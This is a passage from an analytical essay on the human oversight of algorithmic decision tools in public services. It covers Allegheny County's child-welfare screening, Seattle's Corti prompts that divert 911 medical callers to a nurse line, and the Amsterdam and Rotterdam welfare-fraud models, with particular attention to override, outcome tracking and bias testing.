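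Staff need time to challenge a system because checking its output takes longer than agreeing with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners had time to inspect the records themselves, and earlier research links time pressure to overreliance. Dutch parking reviewers who get through dozens of images a minute don't have that time, and Polish advisers were also short of it.

Feedback probably explains less of the difference. A screener can learn that a dismissed family was in danger if the hotline gets another call, but usually hears nothing when a dismissal was right. In 2024 the county still listed tailored feedback on overrides as a future task. Allegheny's staff did fairly well without such feedback, although it might have helped with the scores that were too high.

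Allegheny and Poland seem to differ most clearly in how hard it was for staff to disagree with the system. Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report, but this often didn't stop them. Some still told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The EDPS adds that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that turns out to be correct.

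The county has since changed which decisions require an override. During the fault, only a high score set a default, so a screener could investigate a family with a wrongly low score without overriding anything. Under the low-risk protocol, a score that was too low because of missing history could make dismissal the default for a family with older children, and a supervisor would have to override the system to investigate. Staff might well do so, but the 2016 and 2017 data can't show how often.

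### An AI summary of a care assessment

A newer kind of tool takes away some of these advantages. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work with or make policy on AI in British public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and if she had not read it, the person being assessed might not have got the right care plan.

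The account is second-hand and gives no details of the error, but the social worker presumably noticed it because she knew the case. A colleague who took over the file a month later might know only the summary. The original assessment would still be available, just as the databases were available to staff in Allegheny, but people use summaries to avoid reading the original. Checking every summary properly would take up much of the time saved by using them.

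The same interviews suggest that councils would have trouble learning from such a case. Staff had little formal training in AI, some put internal case notes into public chatbots without permission, and councils rarely discussed near misses when they assessed their tools. The account includes no risk score, default or supervisor's approval, and the only safeguard was one person reading the text carefully.

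Language models can't yet take over the checking in this field either. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to test whether models could track families' progress through caseworkers' notes. Because the notes were so sensitive, they used Llama 3.1, which they could run on their own computers. Newer models might do better. The tools could help point out gaps in the work on a case, but they missed the developments practitioners most wanted help with, which took social-work training to recognise.

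### Noticing a wrong score and proving a fault

An Allegheny screener who thought a score was too low could recommend an investigation and give reasons from the call and the records, without having to prove the score wrong. This makes overrides useful, because it lets expert staff protect people from a system they do not understand.

Staff would have found it much harder to show that the tool itself was faulty. They could see a score and a family's history, but not the values the software had used. A single surprising score proves little, because a statistical model will be wrong about some families. To prove that the software was at fault, someone had to compare the live system's inputs with the correct ones and rerun the model.

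Screeners tried to find out how the tool worked. According to the county's review of the research, some ran it again with slightly different data to see how the score changed. This tested how the model responded to data the screeners entered, but the fault was in the data the software retrieved automatically. Staff also felt that the county discounted their feedback on the tool. So while the fault lasted, they could make good decisions about families but could not tell anyone what was wrong.

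De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the inputs. A screener who had just read about three earlier reports would have had a good chance of noticing "earlier reports: 0". They also warn that staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records, which would have made things worse.

The county could have avoided that risk by leaving the screen unchanged and checking the inputs separately. Each week, an analyst could have compared the software's inputs with the case records for a few dozen reports, especially those in which staff had investigated a family despite a low score. This would probably have revealed the zeros within weeks.

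## Seattle's 911 calls: final authority without the evidence to use it

Allegheny's screeners could learn of a wrong dismissal if someone called the hotline again. Seattle's emergency dispatchers speak with the caller and make the final decision on where the call goes. But the city does not track the callers it diverts, so a dispatcher who accepts a bad suggestion from the software may never learn that it was wrong.

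The software, from the Danish company Corti, uses machine learning. Since December 2023 it has analysed every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department and prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas. The department did not tell callers. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the department confirmed this in late May 2026, two months after the *Seattle Times* started asking.

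### A message on the dispatcher's screen

The dispatcher questions the caller while the software analyses the conversation. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told a council committee the software can display a message "based on the words that the caller is using, the pace, the tone". The message suggests a transfer to the nurse line. Under the department's protocol, the dispatcher can make the transfer or keep the call and send help.

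Assistant Chief Chris Lombard says that dispatchers who ignore the prompts face no penalty. This is management's account, and dispatchers may feel pressure to follow the prompts even without a formal rule, as some Allegheny screeners did with their flag. Still, dispatchers can disagree more easily than those screeners could, because a prompt doesn't affect the call unless the dispatcher acts on it.

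The nurse line opened in February 2022, before the prompts were introduced. At the time, Scoggins expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most transferred callers still go to hospital by ambulance. For them, the transfer mainly affects how soon the ambulance comes.

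No outside body seems to have certified the prompts. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and rebuilt its call-taking around the company's software. According to Lombard, the department first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls and began using AI during live calls in December 2023. Corti's publicity suggests that live use began earlier. Its chief executive has written that cities like Seattle have had "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, and a 2021 company release on Business Wire describes keyword detection that prompted call-takers to ask about COVID-19. The accounts may differ because the department does not count keyword matching as AI.

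### A third more transfers

In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50 percent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32 percent. If the starting point was the 8,000 transfers a year that Scoggins had forecast, the increase would be about 2,600 transfers a year.

The 32 percent rise in transfers doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the prompts, although The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) infers from it that they do so more often than not. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers a month, and the software now prompts them to transfer about 2,000 others. If they accept 320 of those prompts, transfers rise by 32 percent even though dispatchers reject 84 percent of the prompts. To know how often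 dispatchers agree, the department would have to count prompts as well as transfers. Some of the rise could also have another cause, such as a change in who was calling.

The increase also does not show whether the extra transfers were right. Corti's spokesperson said that the increase "aligned with SFD's protocols", which is a kind of no-fault report. This may be true, but it means only that the extra callers met the department's criteria for the nurse line. It does not show whether the criteria are safe or whether those callers got the care they needed.

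Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Dispatchers who already liked the nurse line may have accepted more of the prompts while the others went on ignoring them. That would at least mean that some dispatchers were using their own judgement, though it would not show which of them judged well.

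Sayre still said "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. But validation in the engineers' sense would require evidence that the prompts serve their purpose in use. In 2026, Lombard said the department had no figures to share publicly on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers.

### Why the department wants the prompts

The department argues that the nurse line helps callers who are still waiting, because an ambulance taking someone with a minor complaint to hospital can't respond to a stroke on the next street. Scoggins told the council that the city had only so many units and "a rapidly rising call load", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). A cautious dispatcher who keeps every doubtful call out of the nurse line may therefore delay help for someone else. Experts whom Beekman consulted also support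 nurse lines in principle, provided they have safeguards for patients.

The department calls its approach to live AI conservative. Corti says that a trained dispatcher makes every decision and that its contract bars it from using Seattle's data to train models for other customers. Lombard says patients' confidential information is not at risk. The software also helps with quality checks, because staff can review only a small share of completed calls. Corti says the older method was manual and used spreadsheets. The software looks for questions the dispatcher failed to ask, and a supervisor can replay the recording to see whether the software was right.

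It's quite possible that the prompts do more good than harm. The city could test part of this with information it still has, because ambulances that the Fire Department orders directly remain subject to time standards. If diverting callers frees ambulances, urgent patients should be getting help sooner than they otherwise would. The department would also need to know what happened to the people it diverted.

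### What happens after the transfer

Before 2022, AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances didn't reach callers within a set time. When the nurse line opened, the department changed the contract to exempt ambulances that the nurses order, and the city stopped tracking how long they take. Some callers wait hours. "They are now out of our system," Scoggins said of these calls. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, has said she would have objected had she known that the city wasn't tracking these response times.

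Pamela Hogan's case is the best-known example of such a wait, but it happened twenty months before the AI prompts began. Hogan, who was 71, called 911 with knee pain in April 2022, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She called 911 back several times but waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she had died and whether the wait had caused her death. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026. Her experience is evidence about the nurse line, where the software now helps send more people, though the city can't say how unusual it was.

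Suppose a 60-year-old man calls about dizziness and the software suggests the nurse line. If the dispatcher sends an ambulance anyway, the crew examines him and writes a report, which someone could later use to check whether the suggestion was a bad one. If the dispatcher accepts the suggestion, the call passes to AMR and the city doesn't learn whether he felt better after talking to a nurse or was having a stroke. The city can therefore learn most about the suggestions dispatchers rejected, even though the ones that may have hurt somebody are among those they accepted.

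A dispatcher who distrusts prompts about dizziness can ignore them on each call. To persuade a chief to change them or turn them off, the dispatcher would need examples of callers who came to harm, and AMR holds any such records. The sub-postmasters had a similar difficulty with Fujitsu's logs, but they at least knew about their own shortfalls, whereas a dispatcher may have made a mistake without knowing there is anything to look for.

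The remedy is to track outcomes by recording what happened to people after a decision, so that someone can judge whether the decision was right. One dispatcher's cases would be too few. If none of *n* patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. After fifty transfers without a bad outcome, the rate could still be as high as 6 percent. It takes 300 such transfers to lower that limit to 1 percent, which would be 80 people a year at 8,000 transfers a year.

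So the city would have to pool the transfers of all its dispatchers and know, for each transfer, whether a prompt appeared, how long any ambulance took and what the hospital found. AMR and the hospitals would have to supply much of this data, which raises questions of privacy and cost. But repeat 911 calls come back to the city's own dispatchers, as Hogan's did, so the department could start counting those without anyone's permission.

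The differences between dispatchers that disappointed Sayre could even help show whether transfers to the nurse line harm people. If each call goes to whichever dispatcher is free, the people who reach dispatchers who favour the nurse line should be much like those who reach sceptical ones. If the first group fared worse, the extra transfers would be the likely reason.

### The Copenhagen trial

Corti's technology has been tested much more strictly for a different job. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which Sayre co-wrote, reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's chances of survival fall with every minute. A dispatcher who recognises one can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance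 arrives.

The software turned the call into text, and a second model estimated from the text whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. On its own, it found more arrests than dispatchers working without it, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Software alone | Dispatchers without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly passed over (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
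| Alarms that were real arrests (positive predictive value) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

These rates imply about 66 cardiac arrests in every 10,000 calls. The software would recognise 56 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, while the dispatchers would recognise 51 and raise about 40. Recognising five more patients would be a gain if somebody can handle the roughly 220 extra false alarms.

The trial tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software analysed 169,049 calls and suspected an arrest in 5,242 of them. The researchers randomly divided the suspected cases, so that dispatchers saw an alert in about half and handled the rest as usual. Among patients who were in arrest, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cases (93.1 percent) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without one. The difference was not statistically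 significant, and with numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from slight harm to an improvement of about seven percentage points.

Algorithm aversion may have contributed, but the result can be explained without it. Dispatchers without an alert already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, compared with 77.5 percent of cardiac arrests overall. The software mostly flagged cases that dispatchers recognised anyway, so its alerts could add little. Dispatchers also had good reason to treat alerts with caution, since most were false, and they could not see what an alert was based on. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the tool gave no explanation of its predictions.

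None of this shows whether Seattle's prompts are safe. A false alarm in Copenhagen might lead to an unnecessary ambulance trip or a few extra questions, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can leave a sick person waiting. The trial also had a clear outcome, because an ambulance crew can soon tell whether a heart has stopped. It is harder to judge whether someone should have gone to a nurse line, and the answer may take days to become clear.

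But Seattle could copy the method by hiding a random half of the prompts for a few months and comparing what happened to the two groups of callers. Callers whose prompts were hidden would get the service that everyone got before December 2023, so nobody would receive less than the old standard of care. The trial would show how many transfers the prompts cause. To learn whether the prompts harm or help callers, the city would also have to track what happened to the people it transferred.

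### The warning in 2019

Four years before the live prompts, a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the Fire Department about using AI for medical calls. She knew of research showing that AI could reproduce or worsen racial and gender bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her memo also named accents and disabilities as possible sources of bias, as EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including planning how to share details with the public.

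According to The Daily Chronicle, the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". The department started the prompts without telling callers, and more than two years later its website still did not mention them. The officer could advise the department but evidently could not delay the project until the department acted on the advice. Headteachers and software developers in Gothenburg had also given warnings, with as little effect.

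Her concern was reasonable for a system that responds to a voice. Software can mistake words that a dispatcher understands when the caller has a strong accent or a disability that affects speech. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, points out that speech processing works best when people are relatively calm, which 911 callers often are not. Pace and tone can also mislead software if a frightened person speaks quietly or someone in severe pain sounds composed. The system could therefore produce too many prompts for some groups or too few. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman she had no idea how the department had taken bias into account.

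A dispatcher can correct for this in a single call by listening to the caller and ignoring the prompt, but cannot see a pattern across calls, such as the software suggesting the nurse line to Vietnamese speakers twice as often as to others with the same complaint. The department could have checked for such patterns before going live by running recorded calls through the software and having clinicians judge the same recordings. The test does not require outcome data from AMR, although that data would improve it.

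### The review that did not take place

Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance, one of several such laws in American cities, requires departments to get the council's approval before using technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or social justice. The Corti prompts never went through that process.

According to The Next Web, the Fire Department itself decided that the ordinance did not apply. A spokesperson reportedly said that Corti was not a surveillance technology because it did not store call audio or identify individual callers. The Next Web credits this statement to GeekWire, but GeekWire's short article does not include it. The lack of a review is well established, but the department's reason for it is less certain.

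If that was the reason, it has some merit. People who call 911 choose to speak to the city, which has long recorded its emergency calls, and a prompt that disappears when the call ends is very different from a camera on a street corner. But Corti has trained its AI for Seattle on residents' calls, so somebody has to keep recordings for that purpose. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review."

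The city had also treated a similar system differently. The Fire Department's computer-aided dispatch software recommends which units to send, based on the caller's problem and location. Garcia and Jones (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, examined it for the City Auditor as a surveillance technology. Both systems use what a caller reports to recommend a response, but only the dispatch software got a review. The two cases are not identical, because the dispatch software holds data that the department shares with several other bodies.

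A surveillance review would have made the department describe the system in public before switching it on. Council members could then have asked about the 2019 memo or what happened to callers after a transfer, though the review would not have measured whether the prompts sent the right people to the nurse line. The existing public record could mislead readers. The Urbanist found Corti in the city's list of completed AI pilots, in an entry about audio analysis of non-emergency calls, although the software was in use on every medical call to 911.

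Lombard said in June 2026 that the department would be open about its AI from then on. He promised to take a planned AI note-taking tool for firefighters "through the whole city process". The City of Seattle's *AI & Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers Corti Assistant, which is probably that tool. If so, the city has reviewed its note-taking tool more formally than the software that helps decide who gets an ambulance.

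### The council's questions

Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, had promised in the spring to look into the nurse line, and on 8 September 2026 he called Fire Department officials before the committee. Scoggins stressed that the dispatcher decides, and Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this, saying it was important that "humans remain in the loop". Officials added that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme's effectiveness but gave no details. The Copenhagen paper lists Sayre as affiliated with the same university, so the city should say how independent of him the evaluators are.

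Kettle told Scoggins that residents want to know whether help is coming and how long it will take. After the meeting, he said the city should track how long people wait for ambulances ordered by nurses and consider setting time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already have such standards, or automatically move a caller up the queue when an ambulance is late. Seattle would need AMR's agreement to make such a change, because the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. "We haven't asked that question," Scoggins said in an interview. "We can ask that question."

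The 2019 memo became public in early November, and experts called for the city to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. No dispatcher can suspend them. The Fire Department turned the prompts on by its own decision and can presumably turn them off the same way. Mayor Katie Wilson, who took office in January 2026, had already paused the expansion of Microsoft's Copilot tools in city government, so a mayor can evidently intervene too. Her administration has promised a framework for judging whether AI uses the city authorised earlier should continue.

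Suspending the prompts would leave the nurse line open, and dispatchers would keep transferring callers to it on their own judgement, as they did when Hogan called. Meanwhile, the university's evaluation could use the city's data to measure how often dispatchers follow the prompts. The evaluators would need records from AMR to learn what happened to the callers.

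## Amsterdam's welfare check: a city that stopped its own system

Unlike Seattle, which is only now evaluating prompts it already uses, Amsterdam tested its system before deciding whether to adopt it. Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) was a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications likely to contain errors. The city tried it on old applications, then on live ones for a few months in 2023, and dropped it when it could not show that the model was fair. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code in 2023, officials handed it over at once. Privacy law kept them from sharing applicants' data, so they ran the journalists' tests on it themselves and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts.

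### How the model selected people

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send the doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, admits in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

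Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over caseworkers' first selection of applications to investigate, so that the city would investigate fewer people and be right about more of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It learned which inputs were associated with a real problem from 3,400 past investigations. It then gave each new application a score and marked those above 0.56 as worth investigating.

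Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application warranted an investigation, a second carried it out, and someone from the income department made the decision, so nobody lost a benefit because of the score alone. Income staff could also refer an application for investigation when the model had passed it, which meant they could override the model in both directions. The entry also mentions work instructions and training against automation bias.

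### The safeguards

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but no independent body certified it. The city also carried out several impact assessments, including one on human rights.

The city also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is unusually easy to read. It calculates a separate contribution for each input, and can do so for some pairs of inputs, then adds them up. A reviewer can therefore see that the number of addresses raised a score and the applicant's assets lowered it. Allegheny's screeners could not see how each input affected their scores. Amsterdam's designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

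Leaving these out does not make a model fair, because the remaining inputs may still be related to them. The training data was also a problem because it reflected caseworkers' past choices about whom to investigate, and the city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often.

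So the city tested for bias, and it first had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model that come out differently under four definitions:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
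| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures in the table, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of it.

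### Bias before and after the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

The team also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

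The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to past investigations that found a problem and more to those that found none. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In an invented example, 60 of 100 investigations of non-Western applicants found a problem, against 45 of 100 for Western applicants. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19 lowers the non-Western rate to 52.5 percent. Opposite weights raise the Western rate to the same figure, so the model no longer learns that one group has more problems than the other.

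The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags when the model was run on old applications. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged because the team had corrected only for nationality.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from the spring to the summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a difference the city had not tested for.

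The model did not save work either. It sent more people to investigators than before, and the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, gives a better account of the pilot. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement could come from what each side counted. If caseworkers flag 100 people and 55 prove to have nothing wrong, while a model flags 150 and 78 have nothing wrong, the model has a lower rate of mistakes but troubles 23 more people for no reason. Lighthouse's version deserves more weight because it published the underlying figures, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them.

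Neither account of the pilot allows a clean comparison between the model and the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced their selection during the pilot, so the city could only compare the model's results with earlier ones. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but that person may have been the enforcement employee who checked the model's flags.

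The makeup of the training data explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 times the roughly even odds in the training data. If 7 percent is also the true share, the real odds are 7 to 93, and multiplying them by 1.27 gives about a 9 percent chance that a case is worth investigating. A threshold that appears to mean "more likely than not" would then catch many people who probably have nothing wrong. Lighthouse concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

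### Why one correction led to other biases

A higher threshold would not have settled the question of fairness. In the table above, about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. These shares depend on investigators' judgements, which may have been biased. If the city wrongly flags 14 of every 100 applicants in each group, it meets its own definition of fairness. But a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate then has a 26 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 35 percent for a non-Dutch applicant.

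The last row of the table gets worse. To bring wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants down from 18 to 14, the model has to flag fewer of these applicants, and it will mostly drop the borderline cases, where it is most often mistaken. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, and dropping these cases widens the gap. Lighthouse found that the gap grew substantially after the reweighting. When groups differ in how often they have problems, no imperfect model can satisfy all these definitions at once.

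Reweighting affected other groups because nationality was not one of the model's 15 inputs. It could change only how much each input counted, which changed the score of everyone with similar assets or a similar housing history. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality made this worse.

None of this fully explains why the bias reversed in the pilot. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications produced fairly few wrong flags in each group. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which does not prove that it was.

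Like Seattle's dispatchers, the employees who reviewed the flags were unlikely to see a pattern across cases. But the evaluators could count wrong flags only by using the employees' conclusions about each application.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other residents that advised on work and income. Officials first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, remembers asking whether it would be "to my advantage or disadvantage". In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

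One of the council's objections was to an early version of the model that used applicants' year of birth. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The team removed age and several other inputs. The council's members were not programmers, but they could read a list of variables and judge whether each belonged in the model.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, made a more technical objection. He warned that balancing the results by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The groups in the pilot would indeed have been small, since just five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, with an average of 50 applications each.

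Critics could object to the system in principle without knowing how the model worked. The Participation Council pointed out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and argued that running everyone's personal data through an algorithm to find them was disproportionate. De Zwart doubted that a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. He suggested building an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

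De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the council's argument about proportionality did not depend on emotion, and it would have applied even if the bias tests had shown a perfectly balanced model. The argument's weakness is that much of it applies to caseworkers, who also go through people's data and guess who needs checking. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which was fairer in one sense but far more intrusive.

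The elected city council could have settled such a question, but it heard about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and nobody could say with certainty that it met this condition.

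A council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April the council members agreed with the alderman, and the city ended the pilot and any further development.

The pilot's end date helped because continuing would have required a new decision. Without one, Smart Check would have stayed off, whereas in Seattle the prompts stay on until someone acts. However, an end date does not guarantee that a pilot will stop. A Dutch advisory panel on the Rotterdam case warned in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) that "pilots" can run for years and become an important part of a municipality's work.

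The city had also decided beforehand that the model had to treat groups fairly and select better than caseworkers, whose record the team had measured. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the system, so the doubt that remained after the pilot counted against the model. In Gothenburg, the burden had fallen on Kronblad.

Finally, Groot Wassink, who decided to stop the pilot, was not on the project team. He was responsible for the department that built Smart Check, so he was hardly independent of it, but he also had to answer to the city council. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The Participation Council could not stop the pilot itself. Its advice changed the system's inputs, but 20 months passed between its call to stop and his decision.

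It also helped that the system was easy to give up. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its own staff had built the model, and its caseworkers could go back to selecting applications themselves.

### The case for another year

De Koning and others on the project wanted to continue despite the results, with about 12 more months to test and refine the model. They had a reasonable case, since the threshold was easy to fix and a longer trial could have shown whether the reversed bias was real. But the team would have had to run that trial on real applicants, and the longer it lasted, the more people would have been investigated because of a model that might be discriminating.

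Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. He calls this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

The city has been slower to deal with the caseworkers' bias than with the model's. By mid-2025 it had postponed a promised report on the subject several times. A 2024 draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the council lists ordinary precautions, such as having a second person check every decision and offering staff training on prejudice. It does not describe repeating the statistical test that had revealed the bias.

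Complaints cannot replace such a test, because a woman under investigation cannot tell from her own case that the city wrongly flags women more often than men. The same letter reports 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but only four complaints since 2020 with the word "discrimination" in their recorded subject.

As Berkers says, the city kept a biased process, but that does not mean it should have kept the model. On the pilot's evidence, Smart Check would have replaced one bias against women and Dutch applicants with another and led to more investigations. Bodaar, who helped develop it, no longer wants AI to evaluate applicants at all.

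### Rotterdam: five years without a comparison

Rotterdam used a similar model on people already receiving welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built it in 2017, and the city took over its development the next year. The model ranked about 30,000 recipients by their risk of receiving money unlawfully, and the city invited those with the highest scores to an interview. As in Amsterdam, a staff member then decided whether anything was wrong.

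Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that 54 of the model's 315 inputs came from caseworkers' own assessments of people. One was a box for general comments, which the software turned into a 1 if it contained anything and a 0 if it was empty. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Nobody had told the caseworkers that their notes fed the risk score, and their manual did not mention it, so they had no chance to object to how the model used their work.

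The training data covered 12,707 people but included only 52 aged under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. In the journalists' tests, being young raised the score more than any other characteristic. The city's internal evaluation found that on some measures the model did little better than picking people at random.

In April 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which reports on how the municipality works, published *gekleurde technologie*. It found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that no one could trace how the welfare model's builders had made their ethical choices. One input, low literacy, could stand in for ethnic origin. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. It was still selecting some recipients at random, so it could quite easily have compared what interviews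 found in that group with what they found among recipients the model selected.

Four days later, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether the practice was lawful. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but kept using the model. That same year, Richard Moti, a Rotterdam politician, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". In July, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) proposed hiring an algorithm expert and setting up an advisory board.

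The city stopped using the model around the end of 2021, more than a year before the journalists published their investigation. According to Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city looked into building a better model but gave up because it could not rule out bias. By then, the governing coalition had adopted a strict rule, which Gemeente Rotterdam describes as a ban on algorithms that base decisions, even indirectly, on data traceable to a person's origin. Almost any welfare model with a language input would break that rule. Gemeente.nu reports that a later audit, also requested by the council, was much milder.

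Both cities eventually applied nearly the same test, Amsterdam after a few months and Rotterdam after about five years. El Aazani and colleagues would have allowed such profiling under strict conditions, with simpler models and some random selection. Their panel rejected literacy, gender and number of children as inputs but accepted age, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had considered discriminatory.

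### What the registers leave out

Residents can look up both models in the Dutch Algorithm Register, which grew partly out of Amsterdam's own register. By April 2026, the Dutch register listed more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026).

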